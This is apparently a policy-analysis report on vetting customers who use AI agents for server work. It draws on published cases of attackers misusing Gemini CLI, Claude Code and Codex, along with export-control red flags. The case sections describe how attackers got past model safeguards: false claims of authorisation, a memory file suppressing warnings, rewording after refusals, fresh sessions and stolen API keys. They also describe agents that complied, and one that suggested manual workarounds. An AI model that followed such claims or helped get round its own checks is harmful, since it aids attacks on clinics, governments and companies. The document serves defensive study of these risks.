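Human review is worthwhile only if the reviewers are accurate enough. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for checking scanned documents that also fits this case. Review is better than immediate acceptance when the chance that acceptance is a mistake exceeds r + c / L, where r is the share of cases reviewers get wrong, c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from a mistake. If reviewers get 4% of cases wrong and a review costs 1% of the loss, the threshold is 5%, as in the table. If they get 10% wrong, it rises to 11%, and a single flag no longer justifies a pause. The rule treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which probably overstates the harm when a reviewer wrongly turns away a clinic.

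*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar series of steps for suspected violence. Software flags an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They may ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police only when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for the number of referrals, but it is very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

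A high threshold can also be a mistake. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister that in June 2025 the company had banned an account belonging to the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge tragedy. It had not told the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible and would now report the account on the same evidence.

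### How attackers adapt

A check becomes less reliable as attackers learn what it looks for. Axelsson warned that the makers of a commercial detector cannot keep its rules secret from intruders, and that the more skilled intruders will change their methods. If attackers in the worked example learned to avoid the first check and its catch rate fell from 90% to 30%, the check would still flag 999 honest customers, but only 3% of its flags would be right.

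A check can become misleading. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text that carried each attack, and the share of attacks that one detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. The detector had been flagging 19% of harmless sessions, so a flag would have been evidence that a session was harmless. They did not test whether the longer attacks would still work. Paperwork checks could mislead in the same way if an experienced attacker keeps tidier documents than a two-person clinic does.

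Attackers can also come back after a refusal. O'Leary reports that the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the perpetrator's name became public.

A document separates honest customers from attackers only if producing it costs an honest customer less than the service is worth to them, and costs an attacker more than the service is worth to the attacker. Economists call this costly signalling. Ticking a box to promise lawful use takes no effort from either group, so nearly everyone will do it and the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. A high fee costs both groups the same and may drive away a clinic before it drives away a profitable gang.

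Confirmation from a client works better, as long as the provider finds the client's phone number itself. An honest penetration tester only has to ask the client to expect a call, but a dishonest one needs an accomplice or a convincing fake company. A signed statement can also work if a lie could lead to prosecution, because only a dishonest signer faces that risk. But the threat does little to deter someone who signs with a stolen name.

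The attacker's cost also has to be counted per use. A false company that costs €5,000 to set up may be too expensive for one hardening job but cheap if it passes checks at twenty providers. The attacker also saves money if the same false company passes several checks at one provider.

### The unknown base rate

All of these results depend on the base rate, which is unknown for security providers. Axelsson called the probabilities in the intrusion example "subjective at present". The next table keeps the error rates of the two invented checks and changes only the share of customers who are attackers.

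| Attackers among customers | One flag is right | Two independent flags are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 13% |

The model therefore gives the conditions a check would have to meet, but it cannot supply real rates. With 1 attacker per 1,000 customers, a check that catches 90% of attackers could justify declining on its own only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 1 in 1,100 honest customers. To justify a report at the 95% threshold, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 21,000. A provider can estimate its false-positive rate by running the check on customers it knows well. The catch rate is harder to estimate because the provider knows only about the attackers it has already caught.

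The checks may also change the base rate. If attackers move to providers that ask fewer questions, a strict provider will have a smaller share of attackers among its customers, so its flags will be right less often than the same flags at a lax competitor.

A provider could try to measure its base rate of attackers by thoroughly investigating a random sample of all its customers. If it found no attackers among 3,000 customers, it could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. This assumes that its investigators would have recognised an attacker who had prepared for an investigation.

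## Cases in which AI agents maintained attack infrastructure

Investigators have published detailed records of several attackers who used AI agents. The records show what the attackers told their agents and what the agents could see at the time, and some include the attackers' own prompts. They cover only attackers who were caught, so they cannot provide the missing base rate. As far as the records show, none of the attackers hired a security provider. Most used general coding agents, so the model developer was usually the only company that could have checked how the agents were being used.

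### Moving a botnet

The case closest to the server job is the botnet of eight dental-clinic computers whose control program wrote nothing to disk. Trend Micro obtained about 200 logs of a Russian-speaking attacker's sessions with Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands. The logs are dated 19 March to 21 April 2026. The attacker works alone under the name "bandcampro".

Firewalls and antivirus programs had started blocking the clinic computers' connections to bandcampro's old server. On 23 March bandcampro had the agent write a two-page guide to the old setup, including how to infect new machines and keep control of them. At 12:42 UTC bandcampro told the agent to study the migration. By 12:48 the agent had started the control program on a newly rented server and connected it to a Cloudflare tunnel.

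Trend Micro's headline figure of six minutes refers to this step, but the botnet was not working yet. When bandcampro returned from a break at 14:20, the agent reported that no compromised computers had connected. By 15:12 it had found that Cloudflare was splitting the traffic between the old and new servers, and it told bandcampro to shut the old one down. At 15:22, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the first instruction, it confirmed that all the computers had reconnected. That is still fast for someone who did none of the debugging. Trend Micro thinks that running such an operation used to require a specialist with years of experience, although an experienced developer could have written the code in a day.

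The agent did versions of two of the four tasks on the clinic's list, setting up a proxy and planning for recovery. The tunnel served as the proxy. For recovery, bandcampro had three text files, about 5 kilobytes in total, from which a new AI session could rebuild the whole operation on another server. Trend Micro expects police seizures to matter less if attackers can rebuild this easily. It doesn't describe the agent doing the other two tasks, installing updates and closing ports, so the agent maintained the infrastructure more than it hardened it.

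The agent did more than bandcampro asked, and even proposed a use for an idle compromised computer. During the migration session alone, it made 59 unprompted suggestions or improvements. Over the month, it produced 89% of the text in the logs. A customer's order is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will provide. An attacker who orders only maintenance may also get advice on running the botnet.

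### What was visible, and when

Before it ran the first command, the agent had good evidence that the server was there to control other computers. Gemini CLI reloads a memory file at the start of each session, as Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* explains. Bandcampro's file called the user an authorised penetration tester and told the agent to leave out safety warnings. The guide from earlier that day described the bots and how to infect more machines.

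The files did not show whether the clinic had agreed to let someone control its computers. A tester the clinic had hired might control the same eight computers with similar software. Bandcampro later asked the agent to list the files on a doctor's computer and to look for interesting ones on another machine, but a tester might also do that to show the clinic what a thief could reach.

In other sessions that month, Bandcampro used the agent to guess passwords for online shops, sort data stolen by malware, and plan a telephone fraud against elderly people in the United States and Canada. A supplier that compared sessions would have had little doubt that the customer was malicious. A supplier that saw only the migration would have had to ask the clinic, and one phone call would probably have been enough.

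The agent did refuse some requests. When bandcampro asked for a tool that would spread through a network and infect as many machines as possible, the agent declined to build one "even for your testbed". It rejected the technique even on the assumption that the tool was for a private test, but it went on managing malware on a real clinic's computers. On other occasions when safeguards blocked a request, the agent suggested how bandcampro could do the work by hand.

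Trend Micro came across the attacker's exposed systems in May 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker's Fraud Campaign* (2026). This was five to nine weeks after the migration and about eight months after bandcampro began using AI for fraud and credential theft, which Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* dates to September 2025. Google did not respond to questions from The Register, whose story appears on Blizine (2026), so it is unclear whether Google had noticed the activity.

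### Claims of authorisation

Bandcampro's cover story was common. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

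The group's sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent and banning accounts, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It does not say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the group operated before being detected.

A less skilled attacker made similar claims for months, describing the work as an authorised red-team exercise, meaning a simulated attack that the target has ordered. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the security research group OALABS, analyses more than 1,000 sessions that the attacker left on a hijacked server. The files document breaches of at least 14 companies. Across all those sessions, Claude reported nine policy violations and OpenAI's Codex reported one, and the attacker usually got past them by rewording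 the request.

Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). A penetration tester does not need to know what criminals would pay for a client's data, so these questions were strong evidence of the attacker's real purpose, but they came after the break-ins. In the server job, such evidence might never appear, because an attacker can get a server patched without discussing income.

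In two cases that the security firm Gambit investigated, Claude recognised a problem and later helped anyway. One attacker claimed to be looking for flaws in Mexican government systems for a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay to outsiders who report flaws, and told Claude to delete logs and command history. Claude replied, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions" (Claims Journal, 2026). The attacker changed approach, and Claude then executed thousands of commands on government networks, according to a news story that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* reports that the attacker reached about 195 million taxpayer records at the federal tax authority alone.

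The other attacker, a suspected ransomware operator, used Claude Code in intrusions at six organisations in late June 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that in one intrusion, Claude stopped after recognising a live system whose owner had not confirmed authorisation. The operator opened a new session, claimed to have permission and repeated the request, and Claude complied.

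Both times the model found a real red flag, a circumstance that should make a supplier ask more questions before going ahead. But the only further evidence it received came from the person under suspicion. In the ransomware case, the refusal in the old session evidently did not affect the new one. A provider could have made better use of the red flags by recording them against the account and pausing the work until the supposed client confirmed the job.

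OALABS argues against making models refuse more of these requests. It says that in many cases the only difference between a red-team exercise and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report. Its own researchers hit several policy blocks while using Claude to build a tool for reading the attacker's logs. These points are a good argument against judging customers by the wording of their requests, since honest testers routinely use the same words, and a reason to find out who is paying.

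### Upkeep of the attackers' own systems

Most of these cases concern break-ins to other people's computers. There is less evidence about agents that maintained the attackers' own systems, which is what the server job involves.

The best example apart from bandcampro's is GTG-20006, Anthropic's label for an espionage operation it links to Russia. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI workflows registered domains, set up servers to send phishing emails, and monitored command-and-control channels for new victims. Agents also checked whether security products detected the operation's malware. If one did, they changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then placed it on disposable servers.

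This is the same cycle of scanning, fixing and scanning again that SHIELDS uses to harden a Linux server, but here the work itself was suspicious. Rebuilding malware until nothing detects it has few legitimate uses outside authorised attack simulation, whereas nearly every honest business needs to install updates. The case is therefore better evidence of whether a developer can recognise the upkeep of malware than of whether it can recognise an attacker who wants ordinary maintenance.

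The third of Gambit's unrelated attackers from the summer of 2026 built an AI adviser into attack software called RAGE, which breaks into servers and makes them mine cryptocurrency. The adviser runs on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and advises the operator on managing the resulting botnet. In this case, the description of the job would have revealed its purpose.

A smaller incident in the OALABS logs is closer to defensive work. The attacker suspected a break-in on one of their own machines and used the agent to investigate, which in an ordinary business would be incident response. During the exchange, the attacker confirmed a home IP address. On another occasion, they asked Claude to edit a CV that gave their full name and location. These details identified the attacker, although the Claude installation had belonged to someone else.

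### Stolen and borrowed identities

That installation came from a software developer who had used Claude to design websites. The attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole installation to another machine on 16 February. The copy included months of records from the developer's harmless projects, so checking the account's earlier history would have made the attacker look like an honest customer. The attacker's files also held other stolen Claude installations, which suggests that the attacker stole them routinely.

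Attackers can get the same benefit from a stolen API key, the secret code that a customer's software uses to identify itself to a model developer. The developer bills the key's owner and may also attribute the attacker's requests to that owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, who attacked European political parties and related organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys and mixed its requests with those of the real owners. At least 14 of the 42 organisations on the hacktivist's list suffered break-ins.

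Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, used one stolen key for about three weeks. Zerofot, another operation that Gambit studied, collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials from 1,742 computers in seven weeks, including some for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Gemini. Its operator had told Codex that the work was for an authorised hacking exercise. Cisco's security researchers also found attackers who appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

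Checking identity documents helps only if the person who passes the check is the person who then uses the account. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, used automated tools to get through identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces and kept the verified accounts for later. It also tricked people into completing genuine checks and then took over their verified sessions. Anthropic does not report that GTG-50020 used either method to obtain an account with an AI company. GTG-50020 stole keys for AI access, including those of an AI vendor, and tried but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model.

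A security provider should still take the methods seriously, because its identity checks would probably resemble an exchange's. The methods also show how one false identity can pass several checks.

Some attackers may have legitimate security credentials of their own. One attacker in the ShinyHunters case claimed to have received bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. In a Chinese-speaking espionage operation, one operator had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing at another. A bounty record or a security job is evidence of skill, and often of honest work, but it does not show how the person intends to use a particular server.

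Stolen access leaves traces, such as a web designer's account suddenly probing company networks. The provider can ask the account holder about the change, using contact details it recorded earlier. This is usually better than reporting the account immediately or banning it permanently, since the account holder may be another victim. If the key is being used in an attack, the provider can suspend it while waiting for a reply.

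### Who noticed

In the table, "None reported" means that the published account gives no cover story. The evidence column lists what was in the sessions, whether or not anyone looked at it.

| Case | Declared purpose | Real purpose | Evidence in the sessions | Who noticed, and how late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental-clinic botnet (Trend Micro) | Authorised penetration test | Botnet control, fraud | Guide to infecting machines | Trend Micro, five to nine weeks after the migration |
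| 2025 espionage campaign (Anthropic) | Defensive testing for security firms | Espionage | Sustained attacks on many organisations | Anthropic, delay unpublished |
| GTG-20006 (Anthropic) | None reported | Espionage | Malware rebuilt after each detection | Anthropic, delay unpublished |
| GTG-50029 (Anthropic) | None reported; used other customers' keys | Political hacking | Attacks on party and media websites | Anthropic, after a month-long campaign |
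| GTG-50020 (Anthropic) | None reported; used other customers' keys | Theft, extortion | Similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days | Anthropic, delay unpublished |
| GTG-50014 (Anthropic) | None reported; used other customers' keys | Theft, extortion | Bulk theft of customer data | Anthropic, after one key had been in use for three weeks |
| Attacks on 14 companies (OALABS) | Authorised red-team exercise | Data theft | Estimates of what the data would sell for | Owner of a hijacked server, about four months after the theft of the Claude installation |
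| Mexican government (Claims Journal) | Bug bounty | Data theft | Orders to delete logs | Gambit; Anthropic's bans followed |
| Suspected ransomware operator (Help Net Security) | Authorised vulnerability test | Extortion | Databases copied from live systems | Gambit, within about two months |
| Zerofot (Help Net Security) | Authorised hacking exercise | Credential theft | Keys from 1,742 computers | Gambit, after at least seven weeks of collection |
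| RAGE (Help Net Security) | None reported | Cryptocurrency mining | Requests for advice on running a botnet | Gambit, delay unpublished |

In most of these cases the sessions contained strong evidence of an attack, but much of it appeared only after harm had begun, and an outsider often found it before the developer is known to have acted. The exceptions are Anthropic's own cases, which is to be expected because the company was publishing attacks it had detected.

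### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as notable and novel examples, not typical ones. Guru and colleagues studied a much wider group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026. The researchers had enough detail on each account to match its activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and they recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

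They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three components: the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They then sorted the scores into low, medium, high and critical risk. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to avoid this. Suppose an account scores 0.9 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying gives 0, but an equally weighted sum gives 60 out of 100. (The numbers are invented, as is the equal weighting.)

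The additive score is a sensible way to decide which cases to investigate first. Guru and colleagues point out that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also does not give the probability that a customer is an attacker, because Anthropic had already banned every account in the study for malicious activity. A provider therefore could not compare a score of 60 with the 50% threshold for declining work.

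The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more accounts being used inside networks that attackers had already entered, and more specialised attackers building command-and-control infrastructure. They take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

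Better detection could in principle explain the entire rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above, from 33% to 56%. In the first half, there was about one such account for every two low-risk ones. If Anthropic became about two and a half times better at finding the riskier accounts, and no better at finding the others, the share would rise by that much even if attackers' behavior had not changed. The study does not report detection rates that would separate this explanation from a real change in attackers' behavior.

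Evidence from the victims' side makes it more plausible that the increase was real. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports explosive growth in successful attacks by AI agents during the three weeks before 23 November 2026. Its evidence comes from researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, and does not depend on how well Anthropic monitors its accounts. But it dates from eight months after the study period, so it cannot show what caused the earlier rise.

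### Attackers whom nobody caught

All of this evidence comes from attackers who either triggered a developer's detection or made a mistake. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, says it could collect attackers' prompt logs because "actors make mistakes". SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* reports that attackers' own security errors also exposed Gambit's three cases from the summer of 2026. Attackers who protect their logs and stay below a developer's alarm thresholds would not appear in this evidence.

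The leaked logs prove that some attackers got substantial help before anyone stopped them, but they cannot show how often this happens. The ten policy violations across 1,000 sessions in the OALABS logs do not mean that safeguards catch 1% of attacks, because all the sessions came from one attacker and some of the work, such as editing a CV, was harmless. The logs also record only what the agent reported on the attacker's machine, so they would not show whether the developer was quietly investigating.

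Developers could make leaked logs more useful by disclosing whether they had banned the attacker before the logs came to light. If outsiders found 20 attackers and the developer had already banned 12 of them, a first estimate of its catch rate would be 60%. The true rate would probably be lower, because attackers careless enough to leave logs online are probably also easier for the developer to catch. The published cases are too few, and the information disclosed about them varies too much, to support even this rough estimate.

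They also do not count the honest users whom developers wrongly banned. Guru and colleagues do not report how many owners appealed or how many bans Anthropic reversed. OALABS's trouble building its log reader shows that safeguards do stop honest security researchers, but one group's experience is not enough to estimate a false-positive rate.

No attacker in the published cases asked an agent only for hardening. That is weak evidence that none exist, because investigators recognised the attackers described here by their malware, their stolen data or their attacks on other people's systems.

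## End-use certificates and red-flag lists in export control

The attackers in the published cases told an AI agent their purpose in a typed sentence, and nobody could hold them to it. Exporters of sensitive goods often ask for an end-use certificate, a statement signed by the buyer, and sometimes confirmed by a government, of who will use an item, for what purpose, and under what limits on transfer. A buyer can still lie on the certificate, but it gives the supplier specific claims to check, and a false statement can lead to prosecution.

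### What a certificate contains

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls, publishes a list of what end-use certificates commonly contain. The table pairs each of the usual fields with a counterpart for the server job.

| Field | What the buyer states | What the supplier can compare it with | Counterpart in the server job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Names and addresses of the buyer, any middlemen and the end user | Company registers, lists of restricted parties | The customer, any reseller and the reseller's client |
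| Item | Description, quantity and value | What such a buyer would normally need | Addresses and number of servers |
| Declared use | What the item is for, and where | The end user's line of business | What the server does and who connects to it |
| Limits on transfer | A promise not to resell or re-export without permission | Nothing at signing; later, where the item is | A promise not to lease the server to others |
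| Consent to later checks | Permission to inspect | Whether the buyer keeps to it | Permission to look at the machine again |
| Signature | Name and position of the person responsible | That person's answer on an independently found phone number | The same |
| Government confirmation | A ministry's stamp or letter | The ministry's own records | Usually none |

A field on an end-use certificate is easy to check if someone other than the buyer has a record of the same fact, but the answer must also be specific enough to be false. "Pumping acid at our fertiliser plant" is false if there is no plant, while "industrial use" fits almost anything. On the standard US form, BIS-711, the buyer must choose between using the item, building it into a product, reselling it and re-exporting it, so a buyer who ticks "use" while planning to resell has clearly lied. A security provider could similarly ask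 whether a customer uses a server itself or leases it to someone else.

The limits on transfer are harder to check because nobody can tell at signing whether the buyer will keep to them. The certificate therefore also needs the buyer's consent to a later inspection. That consent would matter even more in security work, since hardening a system is meant to keep outsiders out. A provider could ask to reconnect after thirty days. An attacker could agree and then lock the provider out, but the provider would then have a reason to ask questions before doing any more work.

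A supplier can expose a forged stamp by asking the ministry to confirm it, but that confirmation can't show that the ministry told the truth. No ministry is likely to vouch for a clinic's web server, so a provider would have to rely on registers, clients and its own observations.

### False certificates and front companies

In 2003 Asher Karni, an electronics dealer in Cape Town, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from a US manufacturer through a broker in New Jersey. Hospitals use these fast high-voltage switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also detonate nuclear weapons. The paperwork listed a hospital in Soweto as the end user, but an anonymous informant told US authorities that the switches were going to Pakistan. At the government's request, the manufacturer disabled the first 66 before shipping them, and investigators followed them to Pakistan. US agents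 arrested Karni on 1 January 2004.

The hospital existed and the declared use was a genuine one, so a check of the company register would have found nothing wrong. The quantity was suspicious, because a hospital needs only a handful of these switches.

Arc Electronics, a company in Houston, told suppliers that it made traffic lights. According to an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in October 2012, it manufactured nothing and exported microelectronics to Russia, including for military users. Its owner, Alexander Fishenko, told a Russian buyer to make sure that an end-use certificate mentioned fishing boats, not anti-submarine boats. The prosecutors relied partly on intercepted calls and emails, but a supplier who asked to visit Arc's factory would have had a good chance of discovering much earlier that the company made nothing.

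A genuine certificate can be as misleading as a forged one. In March 1999 Ukraine sent 68 tonnes of weapons to Burkina Faso after receiving a certificate that named the country's defence ministry as the end user. A UN panel of experts traced the weapons through the aircraft that carried them, and reported in December 2000 that they had soon gone on to Liberia, which was under an arms embargo. Checking the signature would not have helped, because it was the promise to keep the weapons in Burkina Faso that was false.

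An informant, intercepted messages and flight records exposed these three deceptions. As with the leaked AI logs, the cases involve only people who were caught, so they cannot show how often a false certificate succeeds. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026) notes that a UN panel documented hundreds of cases of North Korea evading sanctions between 2009 and 2024.

Arnold expects AI to speed up existing methods more than change them. Models can already forge bank statements, driving licences and ship registrations in bulk, and can handle the paperwork for a network of shell companies. The forecast relies heavily on interviews and official reports, so it is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. Easier forgery makes any document weaker evidence, but AI is much less help to an attacker who has to produce a real client when the provider calls.

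### What an exporter knows, and when it has to ask

Under US rules, an exporter first checks whether the item is on a control list and needs a licence for the destination. Even an unlisted item may need a licence because of how the buyer plans to use it. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers any item under BIS's jurisdiction, which could include an ordinary laptop, if the exporter has "knowledge" that someone intends it even partly for military intelligence in Russia, China or several other countries. BIS also prohibits going ahead with a transaction if you know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

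Much therefore depends on "knowledge", which includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. Regulators may infer it from conscious disregard of known facts or from wilful avoidance of facts. An article on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog dates this standard in the export rules to 1996. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing "high probability" and adding a "reasonable person" test, which would have made it easier to hold careless exporters responsible, but the old wording is still in force.

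BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains what an exporter should do in practice:

1. Look for red flags in the information that reaches the company.
2. If there are none, rely on what the customer says, unless a specific rule requires more.
3. If there is a red flag, ask about the end use, the end user and the destination.
4. Reconsider everything in light of the answer, and go ahead only if it explains the red flag.
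5. If doubts remain, decline the sale, or give BIS the facts and wait.

An exporter that goes ahead despite an unexplained red flag risks a finding that it had "knowledge". It also can't protect itself by avoiding information. For example, BIS says that telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what a product is for would not shield a company from liability, and would usually be treated as an aggravating factor.

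BIS adds that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. An AI agent isn't an employee, but its session records are information that reaches the provider in the normal course of business. A provider that set its agent to discard the list of machines connecting to a server, so that nobody would have to think about them, would be doing something a lot like what BIS calls self-blinding.

Like the invented cost table for security providers, the procedure sets a lower threshold for asking than for refusing. An exporter must ask a question after one red flag, but refuses only if doubts remain after the answer. BIS does not put numbers on either threshold.

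Step 2 requires much less of exporters, who generally have no duty to verify what a customer tells them when there is no red flag. This keeps ordinary trade moving, but the whole system then depends on exporters recognising red flags.

### Which red flags carry over

BIS lists 29 red flags. Twelve of them concern military parts, advanced chips, AI model weights or company ownership, and have little direct use in the server job. Flag 28, the only one about selling computing as a service, is also out of date because it refers to a control on AI model weights that BIS removed in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains. Flag 29 concerns buyers partly owned by restricted companies, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

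Most of the other seventeen have a reasonable counterpart in security work.

| BIS red flag | Counterpart in security work | Honest customers who would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to give the end use, or evasive about re-export (1, 12) | Won't say what the server does or who uses it | Firms with confidential clients |
| Product does not fit the business (2) | A small bakery wants hidden relays in six countries | Firms with an unusual side project |
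| Little or no business background (4) | New company and new domain | Start-ups |
| Cash for something buyers normally finance (5) | Large prepayment in cryptocurrency | People who value privacy |
| Declines routine installation, training or maintenance (7) | Declines monitoring or a follow-up check | Firms with their own security staff |
| Freight forwarder as final destination, or unknown final user (9, 21) | Reseller named as the end user | Legitimate hosting companies |
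| Asks for service on an item with a doubtful licence history, or one altered for a more advanced use (22, 23) | Asks for upkeep of a server whose function has changed since the last job | Firms that reuse old servers |
| New customer shares managers, or a custom order, with a restricted company (24, 25) | New account asks for work on a banned customer's server | Buyers of second-hand machines |

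Four flags are too closely tied to physical trade to carry over to AI agents: a product too advanced for the destination country, vague delivery dates, odd packaging and an abnormal shipping route. For example, shipping a crate through three unrelated countries is suspicious, but it is normal for web traffic to pass through a proxy.

The flag about customers who don't understand the product (6) could even mislead a provider. A buyer who doesn't know what a precision laser can do is probably buying it for somebody else. But a customer who doesn't understand the security help they're buying is probably the kind the service is for, and an attacker might well give better technical answers.

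An attacker can avoid many of the flags in the table by preparing a plausible story. The flags about altered items and returning customers are harder to avoid, because the supplier compares the new request with its own records. In the suspected ransomware case, for example, the operator's second request would have triggered something like flag 25 if there had been a record of Claude's refusal.

BIS describes its red-flag lists as illustrations and gives no error rates or weights, so a provider cannot use them to calculate how likely a customer is to be an attacker. The provider should also be careful about counting flags, because several can have the same cause. For example, a customer who is reluctant to discuss a confidential client may trigger flags 1, 12 and 21 for that reason alone.

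### The EU's rule on cyber-surveillance

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 has a separate rule for cyber-surveillance items, which it defines as products specially designed to watch people covertly by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Even if such a product is on no control list, an exporter needs a licence to sell it once national authorities have warned that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

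In the United States, the exporter has to judge for itself whether an answer explains a red flag, although it can take the case to BIS. The EU rule requires the exporter to notify the authority, but only if it is "aware" of a harmful purpose, which the European Commission's 2024 guidelines interpret as having positive knowledge rather than a suspicion. A security provider might prefer the US threshold for asking questions and the EU arrangement for deciding difficult cases, provided the authority answered soon enough for the provider to protect the customer's server.

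Neither approach would make hardening a controlled item. The regulation's preamble lists network security among the commercial uses that generally do not carry the risks it addresses. That is sensible for a rule about spyware, but it classifies the job by technique, so hardening the clinic's server and hardening the attacker's fall into the same category.

### Whether the law covers services

The next table covers a US company that knowingly hardens a server abroad. It compares work for a criminal gang with work for a Russian military-intelligence unit because the law treats them very differently. It also includes the EU rule for comparison.

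| Rule | Ransomware gang's server | Military-intelligence unit's server |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on exported items | Only if the provider transfers an item that needs a licence | Any item under BIS's jurisdiction that the provider transfers |
| US limits on "support" | No | Yes |
| US defence-service rules | No | Only if the work involves a defence article or military training |
| US end-use condition for cybersecurity items | Not for hardening | Not for hardening |
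| EU cyber-surveillance rule | No | No |
| US Treasury sanctions | Yes, if the gang or its owner is on the list | Yes, if the unit is on the list |

Export rules mostly apply to things that move. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It has also generally held that letting people abroad use software on a US server is not an export if they can't download it. A security agent that runs on the provider's computers and sends commands to the customer's seems to fit that description. A hardening script that the customer keeps, like the one SHIELDS produces, is closer to an exported item.

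The limits on "support" do cover services. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires US persons, including companies, to have a licence before performing any service they know may assist certain end uses or end users. The end uses include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the countries covered differ for each. The end users include military-intelligence organisations in Russia, China and several other countries, and BIS reviews applications to help them with a presumption of denial. A US provider that knowingly patched such an organisation's command-and-control server would need a licence even if it transferred no software.

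This list does not include ransomware gangs, and it does not name civilian intelligence agencies. Congress widened BIS's powers in December 2022 to cover services for foreign "military, security, and intelligence services", and in July 2024 BIS proposed a rule to use those powers. The text in force in August 2026 still covered only the narrower category.

Arms rules have a similar gap. eCFR's *Defense service* defines the term as helping foreign persons repair, maintain or use defence articles, supplying controlled technical data, and providing military training. Securing the computer that aims a missile would probably qualify, but an ordinary Linux server is not a defence article, even if a criminal rents it.

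The State Department (2024) proposed to extend these rules to paid help that supports or improves a foreign government's intelligence activities, including help given to its proxies or agents. The extended rules would have come much closer to covering the server job. But the proposal exempted IT services that support ordinary business activities, such as servers, operating systems and basic network security applications. It also exempted software maintenance and repair, on the grounds that Commerce's rules should cover them. A provider patching a spy agency's attack server could have argued that it was only maintaining software. As of June 2026, the definition does not include the proposed changes.

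The US rule worded most closely to the server problem is a licence exception for cybersecurity items, mainly tools for delivering or controlling intrusion software and for monitoring internet traffic. BIS finalised the exception in *Information Security Controls* (2022). The exception, set out in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, lets exporters send these items to many destinations without a licence. It does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator of the information system".

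The export condition rightly depends on permission from the owner of the system that the tool will affect, who in an attack is the victim. AWS's domain check instead tests whether the customer controls the machine the agent will work on, and an attacker can prove that. According to Mondaq's *BIS revises export controls on cybersecurity items used for malicious cyber activity*, BIS added the same condition to its encryption exception so that exporters could not use that exception to avoid it.

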